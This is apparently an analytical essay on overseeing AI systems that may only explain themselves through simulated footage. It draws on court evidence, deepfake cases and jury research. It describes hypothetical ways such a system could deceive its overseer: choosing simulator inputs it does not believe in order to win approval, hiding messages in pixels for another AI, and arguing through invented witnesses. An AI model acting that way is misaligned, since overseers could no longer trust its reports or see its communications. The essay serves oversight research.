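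On this evidence, an overseer who sees a generator's output but not its internal state probably misses little of its knowledge of physics. But Ghorbani's main results are about human movement, and neither study covers the language model that specifies what to draw. That model could estimate a strong wind but request footage of a light one, leaving no trace of its estimate in the generator.

### Whether pictures influence a model's answer

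Some models use pictures while they reason, for example by zooming in on part of a photograph before answering a question about it. Showing these pictures to an overseer reveals part of the reasoning only if the model would have answered differently without them.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) counts reasoning as faithful only if both its pictures and its words help cause the answer. Checking whether the answer is correct cannot establish this. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) explains that a model can reach a correct answer through steps that misdescribe the image, or describe the image accurately at every step and still get the answer wrong.

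Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the evidence it cites by changing that evidence. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) has a model first explain its answer by naming only the objects that matter, and then give the answer. If the model names a stop sign as the deciding object, removing the sign from the picture should change the answer. An explanation can fail this test even when the answer is right. Motamed and colleagues saw something similar when Gemini 1.5 Pro identified generated videos. It was right up to 87 per cent of the time, but the reasons it gave often had nothing to do with what was on screen.

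The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. Replacing written explanations with pictures would not avoid this problem, since a model that can reach a conclusion without writing out its reasoning would not need to draw it either.

Under the visual restriction, the system may well make the footage after deciding, in which case the footage cannot have influenced the decision. The commander could test this by changing the simulated wind until flames cover the eastern road, then giving the new footage back to the system. If the system still recommends the road, its recommendation is based on something other than the footage. It might have a good reason, such as a weather report, but the commander has not seen it.

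### Information hidden in pictures

A picture can also contain information that people cannot see. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Casey Chu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. Training rewarded the system when the photograph it rebuilt from a map matched the original. The rebuilt photographs contained details that the maps did not visibly show, such as small features on a roof. The system had stored these details in the maps as a faint pattern, which made the rebuilt photographs more accurate and so increased the reward, although it had not been instructed to hide information.

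Even a single frame can hold a long hidden message. Changing each colour value in a 1280 × 720 frame by at most one step out of 256 would be practically invisible and could store about 345 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. Ordinary video compression would destroy such a message, though a trained system might find an encoding that survives. Hidden messages matter most if another AI system also watches the footage, because the two systems could then exchange arguments or instructions that the overseer never sees, which would defeat a rule against arguing in words. Redrawing the scene from its listed inputs with the overseer's own renderer would remove any message hidden in the pixels, but not one hidden in the choice of inputs.

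Pictures of a model's internals can mislead as well. Researchers often study what a unit in an image-recognition network responds to by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that these images showed whatever the researchers chose, while the networks still handled ordinary photographs as before. This was possible because the generated images differ from natural photographs, so a network can process the two differently. Bareeva and colleagues later achieved a similar effect without changing the network's architecture in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024).

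In both studies, people made the changes deliberately, so neither shows that ordinary training would produce them. But both show that an overseer who asks a model to draw what it believes needs an independent check on how the drawing relates to the model's behaviour.

### What an external simulator fixes

The overseer can remove much of the uncertainty about physics by supplying the simulator. The AI system then submits a scene and input values, and the simulator, which the AI system cannot alter, calculates what happens. The same equations apply to every claim, and anyone with the inputs can rerun the simulation.

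The overseer has to control both which program is used and the program itself, because using a physics engine does not in itself guarantee correct physics. Thozhiyoor and colleagues needed false examples for their test, so they used Nvidia's simulator Isaac Sim to render videos that deliberately broke the laws of motion as well as correct ones.

Another option is to have a simulator correct the motion a generator proposes. Ghorbani describes systems that do this for human movement by making a simulated body imitate the generated one. The corrected motion is more likely to obey gravity, but it may no longer show what the model proposed. If a robot's planned jump is impossible, the corrected film shows a different jump, and an overseer who sees only that film might approve a plan that cannot work. The overseer should see both versions, because the difference between them reveals the model's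 mistake.

An external simulator does not ensure that the system chooses inputs it believes. *PhysLoop* (2026) describes a request that fixes the outcome before the scene is built. A falling ball must hit a paddle wheel, and one of the wheel's blades must knock a second ball into a basket. Someone then has to find an arrangement that produces this outcome, and a simulator could calculate every collision in it correctly. A system seeking approval for the eastern road can likewise work backward from that outcome to a wind speed in the admissible set.

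When no instrument reading can confirm an input, the overseer can compare the system's choice with its other decisions. Suppose the system sets the wind to 15 km/h in its footage of the fire but stations its own fire crews where they would be needed in a 40 km/h wind. The simulator would produce the same footage from that input whatever the system believed, but the crews' positions suggest that the system expects the stronger wind.

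## How moving pictures sway the people who judge them

An overseer who supplies the simulator and checks its inputs still has to watch the film and decide what to believe. The fourth premise of the case for the visual restriction is that people judge pictures better than they judge an expert's words. Experiments have often found animation persuasive, but the premise requires that it also help viewers tell true accounts from false ones.

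Suppose half of the accounts a viewer hears are true. If the viewer accepts a fraction a of the true accounts and a fraction b of the false ones, the viewer is right this often:

accuracy = ½a + ½(1 − b)

Someone judging from words alone who accepts 60 per cent of true accounts and 40 per cent of false ones is right 60 per cent of the time. If films raise both figures by 20 percentage points, that person is still right 60 per cent of the time but now accepts 60 per cent of the false accounts. The incident commander would be worse off, because sending people down a burning road does more harm than closing a safe one.

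### When seeing the motion helps

The best support for the premise comes from research on intuitive physics. *Judgments of Natural and Anomalous Trajectories in the Presence and Absence of Motion* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985) asked people which path a ball takes after it rolls out of a C-shaped tube lying flat on a table. The ball travels in a straight line, but many people who choose among drawings expect its path to keep curving. When people watched the possible paths as moving pictures, they were much better at picking the straight one.

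In *Influence of Animation on Dynamical Judgments* (1992), Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues found that animation helped people judge simple motions, where only the object's path matters, but helped much less with spinning objects. Cars often spin in a crash. Even a viewer who judged physics perfectly could not work out the driver's speed from the films of the 30-metre skid, because every film is physically correct.

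### Animation in mock trials

In *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury*, Kassin and Dunn (1997) showed volunteer jurors a trial about a man who had fallen to his death from a building and asked them to decide whether he had slipped or jumped. According to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Animating justice?*, the body lay either 5 to 10 feet or 20 to 25 feet from the edge of the building.

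That distance is useful evidence. A fall from a roof 20 metres high, for example, takes about two seconds. A man who lands 7.5 feet out needs to leave the edge at only 1.1 metres per second, slower than a normal walk. Landing 22.5 feet out requires 3.4 metres per second, which suggests a running jump.

Some volunteers heard the evidence only as testimony, and others also saw an animation. A neutral animation brought their judgments closer to the physical evidence. But when the animation showed one side's theory of the fall, volunteers tended to accept that theory even when the body's position contradicted it. The Conversation reported a suggestion, based on this research, that people have a poor intuitive grasp of physics and are easily influenced by computer-generated images.

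An AI system restricted to visual explanations is making a partisan film when it illustrates its own conclusion, while a simulation that the overseer runs on independent readings is closer to a neutral one.

*Technology on trial* (2022) tested the same danger with 238 undergraduates, who received the transcript of a fictitious murder trial. Some got the defendant's testimony alone, some also saw still pictures of his version of events, and some saw an animation of it. Other testimony supported the defendant's story for half of the students and contradicted it for the rest.

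The animation multiplied the odds of acquittal by about five, whether or not the other testimony supported the defendant. Its effect on accuracy depends on how many people would have acquitted without it. The table uses illustrative acquittal rates without the animation of 40 per cent when the other testimony supported the defendant and 20 per cent when it did not.

| Defendant's story | Acquittals without animation | Acquittals with animation |
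|---|---|---|
| Fits the other evidence | 40% | 77% |
| Conflicts with the other evidence | 20% | 56% |

If half the stories are true and fit, and the other half are false and conflict, accuracy rises only from 60 to 61 per cent, while acceptance of false stories nearly triples.

The effect could be weaker in real trials, where jurors hear witnesses in person, discuss the case with one another and listen to a lawyer attack the film. An overseer who watches alone, with no opponent to point out errors, is in some respects more like the students than like jurors.

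Animation doesn't always sway people. *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)* (Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson, 2006) compared animations with diagrams in two mock trials, one about a plane crash and the other about a car crash. Animation influenced verdicts in the plane case but made no reliable difference in the car case. A likely explanation is that most adults already have a good idea of how car crashes happen, while few have any idea how a plane behaves when it stalls.

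If that explanation is right, it weakens the premise, which relies on viewers' everyday experience of falling and colliding objects. Animation would have the most influence over people who lack such experience, and overseers will most want an AI system's help with unfamiliar events, such as a fire moving through a particular kind of forest.

In a much larger study of political messages, *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) gave 7,609 Americans either a video, a detailed transcript of it or neither. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they watched the video than when they read the transcript, but the video changed their attitudes only slightly more. The first result matters more for an overseer, because the purpose of a reconstruction is to make someone believe that an event happened or will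 happen.

### Hindsight and foresight

Jurors in negligence cases have to decide how predictable an accident was before it happened. People who know the outcome tend to overestimate this, an error called hindsight bias. Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006), in *The Propensity Effect*, tested whether animation makes the error worse. The participants were 117 undergraduates, according to the University of Illinois' *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say*. They learned about traffic accidents from either text and diagrams or computer animations, and estimated how likely each accident had been. Hindsight bias was more than twice as large with animation. Roese warned that animation could therefore make jurors more punitive.

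The paper's title refers to a second finding, which is more relevant to an overseer who has to approve plans. Participants who watched an animation that stopped shortly before the collision rated the collision as more likely than those who had seen it happen did. This reversal occurred only with animation that stopped close to the outcome. Two cars heading towards each other on screen seem certain to hit, although a driver could still brake or swerve.

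The last frame of a film can affect a forecast. If an AI system's footage of the eastern road ends as the fire front starts to turn away, a commander may feel sure that the fire will keep turning. The commander should choose in advance when the film ends, for instance at four o'clock, when the last cars have to be through.

### Playback speed and viewpoint

Footage does not show intentions, but viewers infer them, and playback speed affects what they infer. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, showed people security footage of a real killing during a robbery, or replays of violent contact in American football. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, people who watched in slow motion judged the action more intentional than people who watched at normal speed, partly because they felt that the person had had more time to act. Knowing how many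 seconds had really passed did not remove the effect.

In four further experiments, with 2,737 participants, showing the footage at both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. This suggests that a simple remedy for reconstructions, putting a clock in the corner of the frame, would show viewers how much time had really passed but would not fully correct the impression made by the slow film.

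Even a small shift per viewer can matter when a group has to agree. Suppose 76 per cent of jurors would vote for first-degree murder after watching the footage at normal speed, and 85 per cent after watching it in slow motion. If 12 jurors vote independently, the chance that all of them favour that verdict before any discussion rises from about 4 per cent to about 14 per cent.

Viewpoint also affects whom people blame. In an experiment that its author describes in The Conversation, people watched the same animated car crash from different angles, and those who saw it from overhead were more likely to blame one particular driver.

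When a video of a police interrogation shows only the suspect, viewers tend to think a confession was more voluntary than when the video also shows the interrogator. *Evaluating Videotaped Confessions* (Lassiter, Diamond and colleagues, 2007) found this bias even in experienced judges and police officers. Training overseers to watch carefully may therefore be less effective than controlling the camera, or at least showing every event from several fixed angles.

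### False memories

People often check a film against what they remember, but watching the film can change the memory. In *Can Fabricated Evidence Induce False Eyewitness Testimony?* (Wade, Green and Nash, 2010), 60 students each played a computer gambling game beside a partner who was secretly working with the researchers. The researchers later falsely accused the partner of cheating and asked each student to sign a witness statement, but only if the student had seen the partner cheat.

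A third of the students had watched a video that the researchers had doctored to show the cheating. Nearly 40 per cent signed at the first request, and another 10 per cent signed when asked again. Only about 10 per cent signed in the group that had heard such a video existed but had not seen it, and about 5 per cent in the group that had heard only the accusation. With roughly 20 students in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between seeing the video and hearing about it is large.

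AI tools make such edits easy. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 200 people saw a set of images and then did an unrelated task. Afterward, one group of 50 saw the same images again, while the other three groups saw either AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. People who saw videos of edited images had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and were about 1.2 times as confident in those memories.

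Words can have a similar effect. In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) told 436 people about film remakes that never existed, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. On average, 49 per cent falsely remembered a given remake. People who watched a deepfake clip (a video with a face replaced by AI) were no more likely to do so than people who read a short description. Vague memories of film news are probably easier to distort than the memory of a game played the same day, so a short description may have been enough to distort them. The result still counts against the idea that pictures are always more dangerous than words.

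Given these findings, an overseer who wants independent evidence should record what witnesses saw before showing them the AI system's footage. If a firefighter drove along the eastern road an hour ago, the commander should take down the firefighter's account first. An account given after watching the footage may agree with it because the footage changed the account.

### Rule 403 and warnings to jurors

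American federal courts deal with most of these dangers through Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value as proof. Under the drafters' note, evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it tends to suggest a decision on an improper basis, often an emotional one. All good evidence hurts one side's case, so that harm alone does not make it unfair.

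In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge should also consider whether other evidence could prove the same point with less danger. For a reconstruction, the judge would ask what the film adds to a diagram or a table of speeds. If a plan of the junction shows equally well where two cars collided, a photorealistic film of the impact adds little as proof but keeps its emotional force.

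A federal judge in Pennsylvania excluded an animated reconstruction under this rule in *Racz v. R.T. Merryman Trucking* (1994). The judge reasoned that jurors might think the animation more accurate than a spoken account and so accept the expert's assumptions too easily, and that cross-examination might not undo that impression. Kassin and Dunn's results three years later partly supported this concern, but also showed that a neutral animation can help.

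Judges often prefer to warn jurors about an exhibit rather than exclude it. They can tell jurors to use it only for a particular purpose, or to remember that it depicts an opinion, as the judge in *Serge* did. Under the note to Rule 403, judges should consider whether such an instruction is likely to work.

Research on warnings is mostly discouraging. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence still affected jurors' verdicts after the judge told them to ignore it. They complied better when the judge gave a reason.

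People may ignore evidence more readily when they have a reason to think it could be wrong. In an experiment by Kassin and Sommers (1997), mock jurors learned of an incriminating recording that a judge then ruled inadmissible. Jurors largely disregarded the recording if they were told it was barely audible, but still let it influence them if they were told the police had obtained it illegally.

A useful warning about a film of the skid would therefore explain specifically how the film could be wrong, such as "Nobody measured the friction, and at the lowest plausible value the driver was within the limit." A general warning like "This is only a reconstruction" gives a juror little reason to change their mind. But an AI system restricted to visual reconstructions could not add the specific warning, so the overseer would need to get it from someone else.

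A specific warning may still fail when the video shows a person speaking. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fabricated video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many viewers relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt even after an explicit warning that the video was fake, including some who said they believed the warning.

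Rule 403 has an advantage over a warning, because the judge can watch a film and keep it from the jury. An overseer working alone would have to watch the film to decide whether they should see it. Judges who decide cases without juries face the same problem. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) found that judges in their experiments often could not disregard inadmissible information, even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves. Someone other than the overseer should therefore screen the footage first and pass on only what they approve.

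### The animation at Amanda Knox's trial

In November 2009, Italian prosecutors ended their case against Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito with an animated film about 20 minutes long. Meredith Kercher, a British student who shared a house with Knox in Perugia, had died there two years earlier. The film showed computer-drawn versions of Knox, Sollecito and Rudy Guede attacking and killing her. A court had already convicted Guede in a separate trial.

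The film illustrated the prosecutors' theory. No witness had described the attack, and no calculation could have established who stood where or who held the knife. The prosecutors showed the film during closing arguments, so the defence could answer it with its own arguments but could not question an expert about each movement.

The court, made up of two professional and six lay judges, convicted both defendants in December 2009. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, but Italy's highest court ordered another appeal, and a court in Florence convicted them again in 2014. In March 2015 the highest court cleared them for good. It criticised serious flaws in the investigation and noted the lack of reliable biological traces of either defendant in the room where Kercher died, although the film had shown both of them there.

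The film should not be blamed for the convictions, because the first court had heard almost a year of evidence and the dispute over DNA alone could have decided the case. The court also did not accept all of the prosecutors' story. They had argued that Knox resented Kercher, but in its written reasons, which Italian courts have to give, the court described the killing as unplanned and without animosity. An overseer could use the same safeguard by writing down, before approving a plan, which facts support the decision apart from the film, to check whether the decision rests on the film alone.

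### State v. Horcasitas

Judges, too, sometimes see reconstructions with no jury present. Newsday reports that in December 2024, Florida judge Andrew Siegel put on a virtual reality headset to see a confrontation from the viewpoint of a man who had waved a loaded gun at wedding guests. The judge rejected the man's claim of self-defence, so even an immersive film can fail to persuade. In an Arizona case a few months later, a judge reacted very differently to a video made with AI.

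Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, 37, during a road-rage confrontation at a traffic light in 2021. The guilty verdicts from his first trial did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write a victim impact statement, in which people tell a sentencing judge how a crime has affected them. According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025), she kept imagining what her brother would say. She wrote a script in his voice, and her husband made a video in which an AI-generated Pelkey delivered it. Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* reports that legal experts believe it was the first such statement delivered by an AI replica of a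 dead victim.

The figure first explained that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. The video also included real footage of Pelkey. But the figure went on to call the video "a true representation" of who he had been, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026). It told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness. Gault's *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026) adds that the figure also told him the two men could have been friends in another life.

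Judge Todd Lang said from the bench, "I loved that AI." He called the video genuine and said Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" fitted the character he had heard about that day. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes his longer remarks, in which he told the family that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it" and added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence."

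These remarks show how a careful viewer can lose track of a film's source. When Lang said "as you saw it", he recognised that the words expressed the family's view. In the next sentence he treated the failure to ask for the maximum as Pelkey's own choice, although Wales had written the script.

Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, the most the law allowed in this case. Prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7. Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment and received more than two years for that. According to Law360, Lang let the two sentences run at the same time, whereas the state had wanted one to follow the other. The total time Horcasitas would serve was therefore less than the state had requested.

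On appeal, Horcasitas argued that the lifelike video made invented statements seem authoritative and authentic and gave them undue emotional weight. The state replied that the video was reliable because it reflected what Wales believed her brother would have said, the two had been close, and it was consistent with a statement that Pelkey had written himself and that his brother read in court. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at such hearings.

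On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence. Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so he had to show an error serious enough to make the sentencing fundamentally unfair. The three judges compared the video with photographs of a police officer's children at his grave from *State v. Rose*, an earlier murder case. The Arizona Supreme Court had thought those photographs came close to the limit. The appeals judges wrote that the AI video went over it because, unlike the photographs, which captured a real moment, the video "does not reflect actual events".

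They permitted the real footage of Pelkey but objected to the invented speech, which they said "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and what he himself thought. A relative who says "I think he would have forgiven you" leaves the listener free to doubt it. When a convincing copy of Pelkey says "I forgive you", the relative's judgment is hidden, although it is still the only source of the claim.

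The judges concluded that the opening disclosure did not help, because the figure went on to call itself a true representation of Pelkey, and "no disclaimer could cure that error." *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes the problem as one of attribution, since the video presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. Lang knew that AI had made the video, so the problem was not that he mistook it for a recording.

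The finding of prejudice is harder to assess. A message of forgiveness would normally favour a shorter sentence, yet Lang gave the longest one available. The appeals judges admitted that they could not tell from the record exactly how the video affected the sentence, but had no doubt that it did. The video may have made Pelkey seem more alive and his death worse, whatever the words were. Wales told KYMA, in *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026), that she had wanted to humanise her brother, and she told Gault that she meant to sway the judge. But Lang had also heard Pelkey's relatives and friends speak, and he might have chosen the same sentence without the video.

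Wales said the family respected the ruling. She pointed out that no jury had seen the video, since she made it after the verdict, and said that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned it only once. But according to Bot Mutiny, the passage the court quoted from Lang's remarks refers to the video several times. Before the appeal, *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing*, an essay republished by Libertarian Guide, had argued that courts should generally allow such videos within reasonable limits.

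The video depicted a man's opinions, so the ruling has limited bearing on reconstructions of events. Nobody could check what Pelkey would have thought about his own death. A film of a car crash can at least be checked against the skid marks, and an expert can explain how it was made. The decision therefore doesn't suggest that a court would reject every AI-generated picture of a collision.

The visual restriction forbids a narrator, but it leaves room for speech within the scene. Footage of an evacuation could include a resident who leans out of a car window and thanks the commander for keeping the eastern road open. The AI system would then be making its argument through someone who appears to be a witness. A workable rule would have to ban invented speech. The overseer would also be wise to ask for plain figures without expressive faces, since a frightened child's face can sway a viewer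 without any speech.

As of early October, the new sentencing hearing had not been scheduled. Gault reports that Lang will preside again and that Wales is prepared to read her brother's script herself. Lang would then hear the same words without seeing the face, though he can hardly forget having seen it.

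## Fabricated footage and the test of authenticity

The fifth premise of the case for the visual restriction is that testing can find the errors that viewers miss. A court first tests whether an exhibit is authentic, for example whether a video offered as footage from a doorbell camera came from that camera. An overseer needs the same test whenever an AI system presents something as a recording, such as a traffic-camera clip of the eastern road.

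### The low bar in Rule 901

Under Rule 901(a), a party offering an item as evidence needs only enough proof to support a finding that it is genuine. The judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find that it is probably genuine, and if so, the jury decides whether it is. If a judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a recording is real, but accepts that a reasonable juror who believed the sponsoring witness could put the chance at 60 per cent, the judge should let the jury hear it.

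Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of how to meet this standard. Often a witness who was present says that the video shows what happened, or someone who knows a speaker identifies the voice. A party can also point to details that match known facts, or describe the process that produced an item and show that it gives accurate results. Under Rule 902, some items, such as newspapers and certified computer records, need no witness.

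Several of these methods work less well now that anyone can clone a voice. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), the defendant said a recording of a phone call was a deepfake, but a federal court in Virginia accepted it because a witness knew the defendant's voice. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, criticises this reasoning in the committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) because a good deepfake can fool people who know the voice well. Delfino (2025), a law professor who proposed her own change to the rule, warned that neither witnesses nor metadata (data stored with a file about its origin and history) may be enough to detect AI fabrication.

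### How two fabrications came to light

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs asked the judge to rule for them without a trial. They had no lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine of their exhibits, including two videos of a supposed witness, Geri Haas.

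Kolakowski compared the suspect videos with another exhibit that seemed to show the real Haas. The speaker in the suspect videos had a different accent, gestures and expressions, her voice was monotone, and her mouth did not match the words. The footage also looped. In a doorbell-camera photograph, someone had pasted a man in colour onto a black-and-white background.

The metadata also contradicted the plaintiffs' argument. It listed an iPhone 6 as the device that captured one of the videos, but their argument depended on features that only much newer phones have. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, requires at least an iPhone 15 Pro, according to EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who handle electronic evidence.

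In September 2025 Kolakowski found that the two videos were deepfakes and dismissed the case as punishment for submitting them. She also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that the court did not have "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether they were fake. Capra called the videos among the worst deepfakes ever made. The case shows that a judge can catch a clumsy fake when there is real footage of the same person to compare it with, but it provides little evidence about whether judges can catch good fakes.

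A fabrication in Texas got much further. A confidential informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed, and the docket doesn't record why. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court only at the sentencing hearing in January 2026, in *United States v. Hernandez*. The committee learned of the case from a judge's response to a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency.

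In its memo, printed in the agenda book, the Center does not say that anyone used AI. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that nobody has established that they did, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed the fake. A stricter authentication rule would not have prevented the indictment, because the federal rules on authenticity do not apply to grand juries. For an overseer, the case is a warning against approving a plan based on footage that would not be tested until later stages of review.

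### Whether people can spot a fake

Jurors can judge authenticity only if they can tell genuine items from fabricated ones, or at least know when they can't. In a study called *The Authentication Illusion*, law professors Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

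| Type of item | Accuracy | Most common kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting synthetic items as genuine |
| Video | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fabricated |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fabricated |

Legal training did not improve accuracy. Confidence predicted accuracy poorly, and people were most confident about the type of item they judged least accurately. Doing the task lowered their confidence, but the drop was only weakly related to how well each person had done.

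The exact accuracy depends on which 28 items the researchers chose, since obvious fakes would have raised it. A court can also use information from outside the clip, as Kolakowski did. But on this evidence, a commander should give almost no weight to the impression that a clip looks real, because that impression is not evidence when viewers call fake clips genuine as often as real ones.

Software may not reliably detect fabricated footage. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave three chatbots 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora after removing the visible watermarks with a free tool. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95 per cent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 per cent and Gemini 78 per cent. These were general chatbots, not forensic tools, and newer ones may do better. But forensic detectors that rely on machine learning are also difficult to use in court,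 because developers keep changing them and a result may not be reproducible. An article quoted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommends examining a file's metadata and binary structure instead, since those methods are older and more stable.

### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has been considering deepfakes since 2023. Delfino proposed that judges instead of juries decide whether evidence is authentic. She complained in Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* that the committee had rejected her proposal "out of hand". The committee's later draft, Rule 901(c), partly meets her proposal.

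Under the draft, a party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it does, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A judge who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a recording is real would now have to exclude it. In a case like *Burnley*, testimony from a witness who recognised the voice would not ordinarily be enough. If the judge admits the item, the challenger can still tell the jury that it is fake.

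The first step saves courts from investigating every video and makes detection tools more useful. Suppose a tool flags 90 per cent of fakes but also 5 per cent of genuine items. If 100 out of 10,000 exhibits are fake, the tool flags 90 fakes and 495 genuine exhibits, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are correct. If courts instead use the tool only on exhibits that a challenger has given good reason to suspect, and half of those are fake, about 95 per cent of its alarms are correct.

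*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes the minutes of the committee's May meeting, where participants disagreed about how hard the first step would be. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how anyone could present evidence of fabrication if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, worried that the step might be too easy, because a defendant might only need to swear that he was not the person in the video.

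In September, Capra proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression marks
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in the record of who held the file
- glitches in the sound or its timing
- known use of generative AI by the party offering the item
- independent evidence that contradicts it

Brinsa notes that at most two of these describe something a person could see or hear in the item. One of the others is always true when an AI system that can generate video submits a clip. An overseer should therefore skip the first step and require proof of authenticity for every recording that comes through such a system, even if it doesn't seem suspicious.

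### Why the committee has waited

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center asked all federal trial judges whether anyone had challenged an image, video or audio recording in their cases as a deepfake. Of the 931 who replied, 15 said yes, and 10 of those had seen only one such challenge. In May the committee decided not to propose the rule for now, mainly because so few courts had faced the problem.

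Members who wanted to wait argued that judges have long experience with forged documents and that presenting fabricated evidence is already a crime. Others replied that deepfakes are much easier to make and harder to detect, and that a recording of a defendant doing something affects jurors unusually strongly. Even if the committee had published the draft in the summer of 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028.

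The survey is weak evidence that deepfakes are rare in court, because it counted only challenges and would have missed any fake good enough that nobody questioned it. Among judges who had not seen a challenge, 55 per cent wanted to amend the rules, but only 5 of the 15 who had seen one did. Fifteen judges are too few to show much, but the result suggests that some found the existing rules workable.

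At its meeting in Boston on 15 October, the committee heard from a panel that included people from two companies that make AI generators. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, said she does not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also reports the companies' warnings and the small number of known cases. Anderson's statement is a forecast, but her employer would know how good its generators are.

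The draft was still unapproved after the meeting. The evidence amendments that the judiciary had put out for comment in August covered only Rules 104 and 902, according to the Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI evidence.

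Wang, Cerrone and Sevier think the committee's drafts do not go far enough. They would keep the higher standard of proof for items that a party has specific grounds to suspect, but would also make technical screening, expert help and checks on a file's history routine parts of the inquiry. They would not let any single tool decide whether an item is authentic.

### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

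When people know that convincing fakes exist, a liar can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Lawyers call this the liar's dividend. Wang and colleagues' participants tended to reject genuine video, which suggests that some audiences would believe such a claim.

State courts have reached different conclusions about how much doubt is enough to keep a video out of evidence. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), a man on trial for sexual abuse in Iowa said that a video of the act might be a deepfake. The appeals court upheld the decision to admit the video because he had offered only speculation. In February 2026, New York's highest court ruled in *Matter of M.S.*, a family case about videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child, and held by four votes to three that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The furniture in them matched the real room, but the majority reasoned that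 a faker would start from real details, and noted that someone who had held the videos was technically skilled.

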